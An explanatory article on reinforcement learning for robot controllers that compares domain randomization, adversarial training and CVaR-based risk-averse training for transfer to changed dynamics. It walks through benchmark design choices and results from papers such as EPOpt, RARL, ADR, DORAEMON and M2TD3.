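# Domain randomization, adversarial training and risk-averse training: how benchmarks compare them for transfer to changed dynamics

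## Three training goals and how a benchmark compares them

Domain randomization, adversarial training and risk-averse training are three ways to prepare a learned controller for physical conditions that differ from those in training. Engineers often train robot and vehicle controllers in simulation because it is cheap and cannot damage hardware. The real machine may be heavier than the simulated one, stand on a slicker floor, or respond to commands slightly late. Domain randomization aims for good average performance over many simulated conditions. Adversarial training aims for the best possible performance under the worst of those conditions, and risk-averse training aims for good average performance over some fraction of the worst ones. Benchmark results differ on which method is best, partly because each benchmark's designers must choose which kind of success to score.

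### Why a policy fails when the dynamics change

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller observes a state (for a robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), picks an action (the torques of its motors) and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written π, which is usually a neural network here. One run from start to finish is an episode. Its return is the weighted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

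The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. In a simulator, parameters such as mass, friction and joint damping set this rule. Let ξ be a full list of these parameter values, and J(π, ξ) the expected return of policy π under them. The simulator's default values give the nominal dynamics, ξ₀. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes J(π, ξ₀), so it does not reward a policy for performing well under other dynamics.

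In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, then tested each policy over a range of masses. Even a slightly different mass made the hopper fall over as it tried to move forward. No policy trained at a single mass worked across the whole range.

A simulator can differ from real hardware because its parameter values are wrong or because it leaves mechanisms out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists friction, aerodynamics, mass and inertia among the values that engineers find hard to measure, and some of these drift as parts wear. Most simulators also treat a motor as if it delivered the commanded torque at once, whereas real motors lag, and few model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces the available torque. Varying mass and friction in a simulator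 directly addresses errors in those values. It addresses missing mechanisms only when their effects happen to be similar, for example if a lagging motor troubles a policy in the same way as a heavier leg.

Training can worsen the effect of a simulator's errors, because a policy may earn its high simulated return by exploiting them. Small errors also compound over an episode, because each one moves the robot slightly off the simulated path, and its next action then responds to a state that seldom occurred in training. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this closed loop amplifies a gap of any kind.

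Transfer means using a policy, without further training, under dynamics that differ from those it was trained on. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, and they treat minimizing it as the objective of sim-to-real transfer. Minimizing the gap alone would favour a robot that lies still in both settings, because its gap is close to zero. Comparing the returns themselves, as benchmarks do, avoids this problem.

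### The three goals

Domain randomization needs a probability distribution P over the parameters, which the designer chooses. The goal, as Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, write it, is in essence

maximize over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

E is the mean over the draws. In practice, the simulator draws a new ξ at the start of each episode, usually uniformly from a range, and the base algorithm still maximizes return.

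Adversarial training replaces the distribution with an uncertainty set U, the collection of dynamics that the designer wants the policy to withstand:

maximize over π: min over ξ in U of J(π, ξ).

This objective ignores how likely each combination of parameters is, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a neural-network policy, so adversarial training trains the policy against an opponent, typically a second network whose reward is the negative of the policy's. Depending on the method, the opponent applies forces to the robot, alters its actions or observations, or sets the simulator parameters.

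Such an opponent often acts at every time step, while the formula above holds ξ fixed for the whole episode. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, point out that the two versions have the same solution only for idealized uncertainty sets, in which the opponent can choose the dynamics separately for each state and action. But a robot's mass is the same in every state, so an opponent that changes it from step to step may train a policy for a harder, or simply different, problem than the one in the test.

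Risk-averse training keeps the distribution P but looks only at its bad end. The usual tool is CVaR, conditional value at risk. Let Z be the score J(π, ξ) when ξ comes from P, and let q(u) be the u-quantile of Z, the score that marks off the worst fraction u of cases. For α between 0 and 1, the definition in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is

CVaRα(Z) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 0 to u = α.

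In words, it is the mean score over the worst fraction α of cases, and the goal is

maximize over π: CVaRα[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

At α = 1, the integral covers every quantile and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards 0, only the lowest quantiles remain and CVaR approaches the worst case. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) states both limits, though for costs, where higher values are worse.

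CVaR has an equivalent definition that uses an opponent, as adversarial training does. The opponent may shift probability between the dynamics, but may not multiply the probability of any of them by more than 1/α. CVaR is the lowest mean score the opponent can cause within this limit. With α = 1 the opponent can change nothing, and with a small α it can put nearly all the probability on the worst dynamics. Chow and colleagues proved a version of this equivalence for an opponent that alters the transition probabilities during an episode. That opponent has a single budget for the whole episode, so it cannot cause the worst outcome at every step.

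Researchers differ on what counts as a case. In the objective that Rajeswaran and colleagues define, a case is one setting ξ of the simulator parameters, scored by its expected return. But their algorithm runs one episode in each of 240 sampled simulators and learns from the worst tenth of those episodes, so an episode with easy dynamics can be included because of an unlucky start. Chow and colleagues treat each episode in a single decision process as a case and take the tail over the episodes' total costs. For studying transfer, it is natural to treat each setting of the dynamics as a case.

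### One test, three winners

Suppose a test contains ten equally likely dynamics. Policy A scores 100 on the first nine and 10 on the tenth. Policy B scores 75 on the first nine and 40 on the tenth, and policy C scores 50 on all ten.

| Policy | Mean | CVaR at 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **91** | 55 | 10 |
| B | 71.5 | **57.5** | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | **50** |

CVaR at 20% is the mean of the two lowest scores, which is (10 + 100)/2 for A and (40 + 75)/2 for B. Each policy ranks first on one measure, even though the policies and the test are the same in every column.

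For any α of at least 10%, A's CVaR is 100 − 9/α, B's is 75 − 3.5/α and C's is 50, so B leads only when α is between 14% and 22%. At 30%, A leads B by 70 to about 63. At 10%, the tail holds a single case, so CVaR equals the worst-case score and C wins. Without a value of α, "risk-averse" therefore gives little indication of which policy a method should produce.

The measures also respond differently to a mistake about how likely the bad case is. If the tenth dynamics actually occur once in a thousand uses, with the other nine sharing the rest, A's mean rises to 99.91 and its worst case remains 10. Scoring by the mean therefore requires accurate probabilities. The minimum doesn't depend on them, but using it requires choosing the contents of U carefully, since one absurd entry can determine the result.

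### The steps of a benchmark

Training does not always achieve its goal, so the formulas alone cannot predict which method will do best on each measure. In one experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues, a policy trained with domain randomization did worse than an ordinary policy even on the range used for randomization. Benchmarks are therefore needed to compare the methods, and they include the Real-World RL suite, safe-control-gym, RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium and, since October 2026, RobustRLlib. They follow much the same procedure, and each step involves a choice that can favour one method over another.

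Experimenters must decide which parameters vary during training, how far, and with what probabilities. Zouitine and colleagues provide uncertainty sets in which up to three parameters vary. Their largest hopper set lets ground friction and torso mass each range from 0.1 to 3.0 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.0. They give the default torso mass as 3.53, which is outside this range, so a policy trained only on the nominal dynamics never trains on any of the dynamics in the test. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead drew torso mass from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, limited to values between 3 and 9, which makes extreme masses rare. The training dynamics may also differ between methods, since a policy trained on random masses and one trained against an opponent's pushes experience different dynamics even if they later take the same test.

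**Train.** Each robust method needs a base learner, the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy. Four of them recur:

- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) makes actions that did better than expected more likely, under a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), gets a similar effect more simply, by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, for instance 20%.
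- SAC (soft actor-critic), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), reuses old experience and maximizes reward plus entropy, a bonus for keeping the actions random.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), also reuses old experience; it learns two estimates of the return, relies on the lower one, and updates the policy less often than the estimates.

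The choice of base learner can affect the comparison. Haarnoja and colleagues cite earlier work in which maximizing entropy by itself gave some robustness to model errors, so a method built on SAC, which maximizes entropy, may have an advantage unrelated to how it treats dynamics. Zouitine and colleagues built every method on TD3 and trained each for five million steps. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used PPO, TRPO and SAC for their online methods and gave each method its own training procedure and budget.

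Researchers normally choose settings, such as learning rates and the strength of the opponent, by keeping those that give the highest training return. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that this is unreliable when training includes an opponent, because a high return may only mean that the opponent was weak, and a low return may only mean that the policy was weak. They instead selected settings by mean return on a separate group of validation tasks. This is reasonable, though it uses average performance to tune a method whose goal is to improve the worst case.

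Before the test, the experimenter stops training and fixes the policy's network weights. The experimenter chooses when to stop and whether the policy may have memory. A policy with memory can infer from the first few steps that the robot is heavy and adjust for the rest of the episode without changing its weights. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues had no memory, and a ranking of policies without memory may not hold for policies that have it.

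A benchmark runs the trained policy on a grid of test dynamics. Zouitine and colleagues divide each parameter's range into equal intervals and test every combination, so three parameters with ten values each give a thousand simulators. A test is in-range if its dynamics lie inside the range used in training and out-of-range otherwise. The difference can be subtle. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues trained their randomized policies with one friction multiplier for the whole body. Their eight holdout tests for each robot put the highest multiplier on some body parts and the lowest on the rest, a combination that never occurred in training, although each value did.

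The spacing of the grid affects the minimum more than the mean. An extra test point can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so a finer grid tends to make every method look worse. Noise also lowers the minimum, because the lowest observed average tends to fall below the true lowest average when each point is tested with only a few episodes. Zouitine and colleagues ran five episodes per trained policy on each test point, and Chen and colleagues ran twenty.

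**Normalize.** A return of 3,000 may be excellent for one robot and poor for another, so benchmarks rescale returns before they average over tasks. Chen and colleagues use

S = 100 × (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin),

where R is a policy's mean return and Rmin and Rmax are reference returns, fixed for each task and the same for every method. Zouitine and colleagues use

(v − vTD3) / |vM2TD3 − vTD3|,

where v is the method's score, vTD3 is the score of plain TD3 with nominal training, and vM2TD3 is that of M2TD3, an adversarial method built on TD3. Plain TD3 thus gets 0 and M2TD3, as long as it beats TD3, gets 1.

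When the two reference scores are close together, normalization magnifies differences between methods. Suppose plain TD3 scores 1,000 and another method scores 1,300. That 300-point improvement gives a normalized score of 3 if M2TD3 scores 1,100, but 0.3 if M2TD3 scores 2,000. A task on which the reference methods hardly differ can therefore dominate an average over tasks.

A benchmark aggregates scores over test dynamics, seeds and tasks. A seed fixes the random numbers of one training run, and the same method can give quite different policies from different seeds. Zouitine and colleagues trained with ten seeds, and Chen and colleagues with five. The order of aggregation matters, as well as the choice between mean, tail and minimum. For example, suppose the policy from one seed scores 100 and 0 under two test dynamics, and the policy from another scores 0 and 100. Averaging over seeds first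 gives 50 under both dynamics, so the worst-case score is 50. Taking each policy's worst case first gives 0, which is the relevant figure for anyone who will deploy a single policy.

Chen and colleagues define robust reinforcement learning by the worst-case return over a set of shifts, but their library-wide ranking uses averages. It averages over the test configurations for each factor (such as gravity or friction), then over the factors within each task, then over tasks with equal weight. A similar average over the ten dynamics above ranks policy A first and policy C last.

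## The case for domain randomization

The main argument for domain randomization is that it is simple. The engineer changes the simulator and leaves the learning algorithm alone, so there is no opponent to train. Roboticists also have years of experience with it on real machines. In *Push the Limit* (2026), for example, a team trained a full-scale humanoid to sprint and corner while varying mass by up to 5 kg either way and shoving the robot at up to 1 metre per second every 5 to 10 seconds. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), randomization significantly improved the transfer of manipulation skills to a real robot, although the researchers had not tuned the ranges extensively. This record shows that the method is good enough to use, but not that an adversarial or risk-averse method would have done worse on the same robots.

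### The algorithm

Domain randomization has four steps:

1. List the simulator parameters that may differ from reality, such as masses, friction, motor strength, command delay and sensor noise.
2. Give each parameter a range and a distribution.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter, set the simulator to those values and run the policy.
4. Pass the resulting episodes to the base learner, which updates the policy as usual. Then return to step 3.

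Step 4 needs no special algorithm because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[ J(π, ξ) ] = E[ ∇J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

The left side of the equation is the direction to move the policy's weights to raise the average return. A learner such as PPO can estimate it by averaging its ordinary updates over episodes with different dynamics. The equation holds because the designer fixes P in advance, so changing the policy does not change which dynamics are sampled.

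In practice, engineers randomize different quantities at different times. *LocoWM* (2026) drew the mass of a legged robot's body once for each simulated copy of the robot, and redrew other quantities every episode or at intervals within an episode. Since many copies run in parallel, each training update still covers many masses. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) describes the ease of running such parallel simulations as a key factor in domain randomization's success.

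*GzDRL* (2026) gives a small example with a simulated quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum. The researchers trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed by up to 10% every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized dynamics, the fixed policy averaged 440 (standard deviation 176) and the randomized one 643 (standard deviation 232). But the fixed policy had averaged 428 during training, so the changed dynamics do not seem to have hurt it. Randomization may have produced a better controller rather than a more robust one.

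### Policies with memory

A policy without memory has to compromise between different dynamics, because it responds to a given state in the same way whether the robot is heavy or light. A policy with memory can instead adapt by using the effects of its earlier actions. For example, if a large torque hardly moved the leg, the leg is probably heavy.

The possible gain from adapting is the gap between the two sides of this inequality, where π ranges over policies without memory:

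max over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ] ≤ E[ max over π: J(π, ξ) ].

The left side uses one policy for all the dynamics, while the right side uses a specialist for each setting. A single policy with memory can approach the right side if the first few steps reveal ξ without much loss of reward. This requires drawing the parameters once per episode, because if the mass changed at random at every step, past movements would carry no information about its next value.

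Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, illustrate this with a cart that must balance on a slope of unknown angle. The cart's recent movements show how hard and in which direction it has to push against gravity, but its current position and speed do not.

In the influential *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation to push an object to a target with a robotic arm, varying mass, friction, table height, controller gain and other parameters. The policy performed about as well on the real arm as it had in simulation, and it tolerated considerable calibration error. During training, the network that estimates returns received the true parameters, but the policy had to infer them from its own history.

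Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI took the idea much further in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They suggested that if the training dynamics are diverse enough, a network cannot memorize a solution for each and has to learn to adapt. Aljalbout and colleagues class training for such adaptation as meta-learning, separately from domain randomization, but the OpenAI team aimed to produce it with randomization and a network with memory, without a special algorithm.

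### Ordinary learners against specialized methods

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether methods designed for changing dynamics improve on an ordinary learner that simply trains on varied dynamics. They used six simulated tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar (driving up a hill), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), Pendulum (holding a pendulum upright), and two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each task had three versions. The default version kept the parameters fixed, the random version drew them from ranges around the defaults, and the extreme version drew every parameter from outside those ranges. Some of the values were:

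| Task | Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length and mass (each) | 1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Hopper | Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Both robots | Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Both robots | Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

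The ordinary learners were PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), an older algorithm that favours actions that turn out better than its learned estimate. The specialized methods were EPOpt, which after an initial phase learns only from the worst tenth of its episodes, and RL², which carries its memory over from one episode to a second with the same dynamics. Packer and colleagues built two versions of each specialized method, one on each ordinary learner. They trained every policy for 15,000 episodes, tested it on 1,000, and ran the experiment five times. The score was the percentage of episodes in which the policy reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres.

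In the results below, "default" means training and testing on the default version. "Interpolation" means training and testing on the random version, so for PPO and A2C it tests domain randomization within the training range. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: default training with random tests, default training with extreme tests, and random training with extreme tests.

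| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | **63.7** |
| A2C with memory | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO with memory | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt-A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt-PPO | **85.4** | **85.2** | 59.3 |
| RL²-A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL²-PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary learners generalize better than the specialized methods. This is true of extrapolation, where A2C had the best score. Ordinary learners were also more dependable, since EPOpt mostly failed when the researchers combined it with A2C or with memory. But EPOpt-PPO had the best interpolation score, which the overall conclusion obscures.

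That lead comes from few tasks. EPOpt-PPO beat plain PPO by 77% to 32% on Pendulum and by 81% to 40% on Hopper, but the two scored within five points of each other on the other four tasks. A2C trailed because it scored only 11% on Hopper, and without that task it would lead EPOpt-PPO by about 90% to 86%.

EPOpt's advantage may also have little to do with changed dynamics. On the default Pendulum, where the dynamics never change, EPOpt-PPO always succeeded and plain PPO always failed. This may be because EPOpt-PPO collected 100 whole episodes before each update, whereas PPO collected at most 512 time steps.

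The extrapolation score is weak evidence about domain randomization because two of its three parts come from policies trained only on the default dynamics. Extreme dynamics are also not always harder. In MountainCar, A2C scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation, probably because many extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push.

Later work largely supported the finding that ordinary learners can benefit from varied dynamics. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it) on 18 tasks with five widths of randomization. All three could benefit from randomization, but none benefited consistently more than the others. The effect varied with the task, the learner, the width of the training ranges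 and the test, so Packer and colleagues' results, which come from a single width, don't show how much randomization helps in general. Hamed and colleagues did not compare randomization with specialized methods.

In Packer and colleagues' experiments, adding memory lowered A2C's interpolation score by four points and PPO's by thirty. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI later succeeded with a memory-based policy for the Rubik's cube, using roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. Their success suggests that Packer and colleagues' smaller training budget was part of the problem, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

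### What an average can hide

A good average can hide failure in rare conditions, as policy A's did in the ten-dynamics example. Vinitsky and colleagues use this to explain why their randomized policy scored lower than plain PPO on its own training range. On HalfCheetah, the policy did well at low friction and badly elsewhere, averaging 3,864 against PPO's 5,659. But a policy that sacrificed a few cases to raise its average should have had the higher average. The result looks more like a failure to optimize than a flaw in the goal, and Vinitsky and colleagues partly blame optimization too. The friction multipliers ran from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves out the default of 1. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization was the most robust method they tried on HalfCheetah. It also beat plain PPO on Hopper (2,662 to 1,182) and Ant (6,743 to 6,336).

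The objection that an average can hide rare failures is still right in principle. The designer can sample difficult dynamics more often, but only if they know which ones are difficult. Tiboni and colleagues monitor how often the policy succeeds instead of its average return, but they accept a success rate of 50% during training, so a policy could meet their standard while always failing under some dynamics. Anyone who cares about rare failures therefore has to test for them separately, whether training was guided by average return or success rate.

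### Choosing the ranges

In domain randomization, someone has to choose what varies and by how much, and hand-chosen ranges can go out of date. When Akkaya and colleagues reran an earlier policy for turning a block in a robot hand, its average fell from 18.8 successes per trial, out of a possible 50, to 4.0, presumably because the hand and the simulation had changed in the meantime.

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) starts with every parameter fixed at a measured value and widens the ranges as the policy improves. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one randomly chosen parameter to the lower or upper end of its range, draws the others from their ranges, and records the policy's performance. Once it has enough results for that end, it moves the end outward if average performance is above a high threshold and inward if it is below a low one.

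The researchers trained one policy with ADR and another with manual randomization ranges for the same amount of time, then tested each in ten trials on the real hand. The manual policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand, while the ADR policy averaged 40.5 and 13.3. Much longer training with ADR raised the average on the real hand to 32.0. The researchers had not retuned the manual ranges for the altered hand, so the gap between the two policies reflects outdated ranges as well as the benefit of ADR. On the Rubik's cube, their best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as a full solution, in two of ten trials.

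ADR tests one end of one range at a time, which uses a lot of data. Tiboni and colleagues' method, DORAEMON, adjusts all the parameters together by solving

maximize over P: H(P), subject to Pr(success) ≥ α.

H is entropy, which increases as the distribution spreads out, and α is the required success rate, set to 0.5 in the experiments. A further limit keeps each new distribution close to the last. The algorithm estimates the success rate under a wider distribution by reweighting episodes it has already collected, so it needs no extra test runs. If success falls below α, it searches for a nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often.

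After training with 17 randomized parameters, DORAEMON succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a real arm that pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass. ADR succeeded in 27%, training without randomization in 13% and fixed wide ranges in 0%. LSDR, which also adjusts the distribution during training, succeeded in 47%, or 14 trials to DORAEMON's 18. That difference is too small to separate the two with confidence.

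DORAEMON draws each parameter independently, so it cannot represent links between parameters, such as heavier loads tending to have more friction. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) presents GoFlow, which can represent these links because it learns the distribution with a normalizing flow, a network that turns simple random noise into a complicated distribution. GoFlow gives more probability to parameter values where the policy earns high returns, and an entropy bonus helps keep the distribution from narrowing to a few easy values.

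*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added a way to undo a failed expansion. It widens the range of one group of a four-legged robot's parameters at a time, and keeps the wider range only if the robot still walks well within it and has not got worse under the previous dynamics. Otherwise it restores the last successful policy and tries a smaller step or another group. The choice of which groups to vary still matters when an algorithm chooses how far to vary them. In a deliberately unrealistic simulated test that shifted seven groups at once, policies trained by widening all seven succeeded 28% of the time, while policies trained by widening only four succeeded 37%.

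Aljalbout and colleagues describe another way to set the ranges, which is to estimate the best ones from recordings of the real system. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Fickinger and colleagues have proved that such estimates are statistically consistent, meaning that they converge on the right answer as the amount of data grows. Overall, these methods considerably reduce the work of choosing ranges, but people still have to choose the parameters, the definition of success and the thresholds.

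### Timid policies

Wide ranges can also produce slow, cautious behaviour. Packer and colleagues noticed that HalfCheetah took shorter, stiffer strides after training on extreme dynamics, which made it slower but apparently less likely to fall. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid followed a commanded forward speed most accurately after training with medium ranges and least accurately after training with narrow ones. Its error was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow ranges, 0.20 with the medium and 0.27 with the wide.

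A policy trained on wide ranges may seem to be trading speed for safety when it has actually failed to learn the task. In Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing task, the policies trained on fixed wide ranges had not learned to push the box at all, and succeeded in only 0.02% of simulated trials on the same distribution they had trained on. Widening the ranges gradually addresses this problem. Akkaya and colleagues likewise found that policies took longer to learn from scratch on wider fixed ranges, and that automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges during training, learned faster than any fixed range they tried.

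Where randomization does make a policy cautious, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the system first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty. A payload known to within 5% does not need to be randomized over a range of 50%. Memory helps with what cannot be measured in advance, because the policy can act carefully for a few steps and then more decisively. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) proposes continuing to train on the real robot under safety constraints. This may recover lost efficiency, but it gives up one advantage of domain randomization, which is that the robot needs no further training after it leaves the simulator.

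## The case for adversarial training

Random sampling seldom produces the dynamics that break a policy, and adversarial training is meant to correct this. Suppose a robot falls only when its mass, friction and motor strength are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the three values are drawn independently and uniformly, this happens in one episode in a thousand, so the failure has little influence on training. An adversary is trained to reduce the policy's reward, and if it finds this combination, it can produce it in every episode.

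In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) argue that nobody can list every way a simulator may differ from reality. Their method, RARL, therefore keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and trains the policy against an opponent that pushes the robot. They reason that errors in a model act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points opposing motion. They hypothesize that a policy that can withstand every push within some limit will also withstand changed dynamics. This can only work for changes whose effects resemble a push the opponent can make.

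Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to maximize CVaR. They treat the opponent's maximum force as α, because a stronger opponent makes the policy's episodes worse. But α is a probability, and no particular force corresponds to, say, the worst 10% of cases.

### Training against an opponent

RARL trains the two networks in turns:

1. Give the policy and the opponent random starting weights.
2. Hold the opponent fixed. Run episodes in which both act at every time step, and update the policy to raise the return.
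3. Hold the policy fixed. Run new episodes, and update the opponent to lower the same return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then discard the opponent and keep the policy.

A fixed opponent is part of the policy's environment, so each half of this loop is ordinary reinforcement learning and can use any base learner. The opponent has to keep learning because a policy could overfit to one that always pushed the same way.

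Later methods keep the idea of an opponent but change what it controls:

| Method | What the opponent controls | What limits it | Base learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Forces on chosen body parts | Maximum force | TRPO |
| NR-MDP | A share of each motor command | Size of the share | DDPG |
| M2TD3 | Simulator parameters | The uncertainty set | TD3 |
| ATLA | The policy's observations | Size of the distortion | PPO |

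DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the predecessor of TD3. The third column shows what depends on the designer's judgement. With adversarial training, the designer still has to choose ranges, although for RARL and NR-MDP this mostly means choosing how strong the opponent should be.

### Forces, motor commands and observations

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks. The opponent pushed the hopper's foot, both feet of a two-legged walker, the torso and feet of HalfCheetah, the centre of a swimming robot, and a pendulum balanced on a cart. When the hopper's foot was on the ground, the opponent learned to push upward, which reduces friction as a slippery floor would. This gives some support to the idea that forces can stand in for changed dynamics.

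For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO, all at the default mass and friction. They first tested the policies without any disturbance, and RARL had the higher mean return on the four harder tasks. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for the best TRPO policy, and 5,854 on the walker, against 5,418. The best policies were nearly tied on the other three tasks.

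They then changed the mass of the pendulum or of the robot's torso. The default masses were 4.89 for the pendulum, 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for the hopper and walker. Their graphs show that RARL's policies kept more of their return as the mass moved away from the default. The policies also kept more of it when friction changed on the three robots that touch the ground, and under most combinations of mass and friction on the hopper and HalfCheetah.

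RARL improved on TRPO in these tests, but Pinto and colleagues did not compare it with domain randomization. RARL's policies were also often better than TRPO's under the nominal dynamics, so part of their advantage under changed mass may come from being better controllers in general.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, give the opponent a share of the motor commands. If the policy chooses action a and the opponent chooses ā, the robot carries out

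(1 − δ)a + δā,

where the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. This is the noisy-action method, NR-MDP (noisy action robust Markov decision process).

The opponent can reproduce the effect of some changes in mass. For a cart on a frictionless track with δ = 0.1, if the opponent always responds to the policy's action a with −a, the motor delivers 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a, and the cart accelerates exactly as if it were 25% heavier. But the opponent can also push the cart while the policy is applying no force, which no change in mass would do.

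Tessler and colleagues also tried a variant in which the opponent replaces the agent's whole action with probability δ, like an occasional shove. They proved that training this variant converges when every value is calculated exactly, but they treat the neural-network versions of both methods as heuristics.

They tuned both methods on the hopper, using five seeds per setting and 100 test episodes on masses not used in training. They then used the chosen settings, including δ = 0.1, on other simulated robots. On most of these robots, both methods beat plain DDPG under changed mass and also with no disturbance. However, the noisy-action method was hard to tune because slight changes to its settings could change its performance radically.

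In a further experiment with the noisy-action method, Tessler and colleagues collected the training episodes without the opponent's interference but kept the adversarial update rule. Most of the improvement remained. The rule may therefore work partly as a regularizer, which stops a network from fitting its training conditions too closely, rather than by exposing the policy to bad dynamics.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) distorts what the policy observes but leaves the robot and its surroundings unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that a policy facing this adversary no longer has access to the true state. Memory should therefore help, because earlier observations can show that the current one is implausible.

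They trained 21 policies per method, attacked each one in six ways, and reported the policy of median robustness. On HalfCheetah:

| Method | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | **7,117** | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 5,609 | −886 |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty | 6,157 | **4,806** |

The smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its action much when an observation changes slightly. Memory did not protect policies trained without an opponent. These are good results against faulty or manipulated sensors, but they are not evidence about transfer to changed dynamics, which ATLA's tests did not include.

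### M2TD3: an opponent that sets the simulator

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) use the most direct approach in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*. Their opponent chooses the simulator parameters ξ from an uncertainty set, and they stay fixed for the whole episode, as a real robot's mass would.

Like TD3, M2TD3 trains a network called the critic to estimate the return from taking action a in state s. M2TD3's critic also takes the simulator parameters ξ as an input, so it learns Q(s, a, ξ), the expected return under those parameters. The policy does not receive ξ, so it can run on a robot whose mass is unknown.

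The first of the two updates trains the critic. Suppose that under parameters ξ, action a led from state s to state s′ and earned reward r. The critic's target is

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′), ξ),

and the update reduces the average of (y − Q(s, a, ξ))² over a batch of stored steps. As in TD3, the target uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

The second update trains the policy and the opponent together. Let ξ̂ be the algorithm's current guess at the worst parameters, and let

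G = the average of Q(s, π(s), ξ̂) over a batch of stored states.

The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise G and, at the same time, adjusts ξ̂ to lower it. The critic needs ξ as an input so that its slope with respect to ξ can estimate how the return would change if the robot were a little heavier or the floor a little smoother. The opponent can follow that slope without running test episodes at every candidate value, but it will go wrong wherever the critic is inaccurate.

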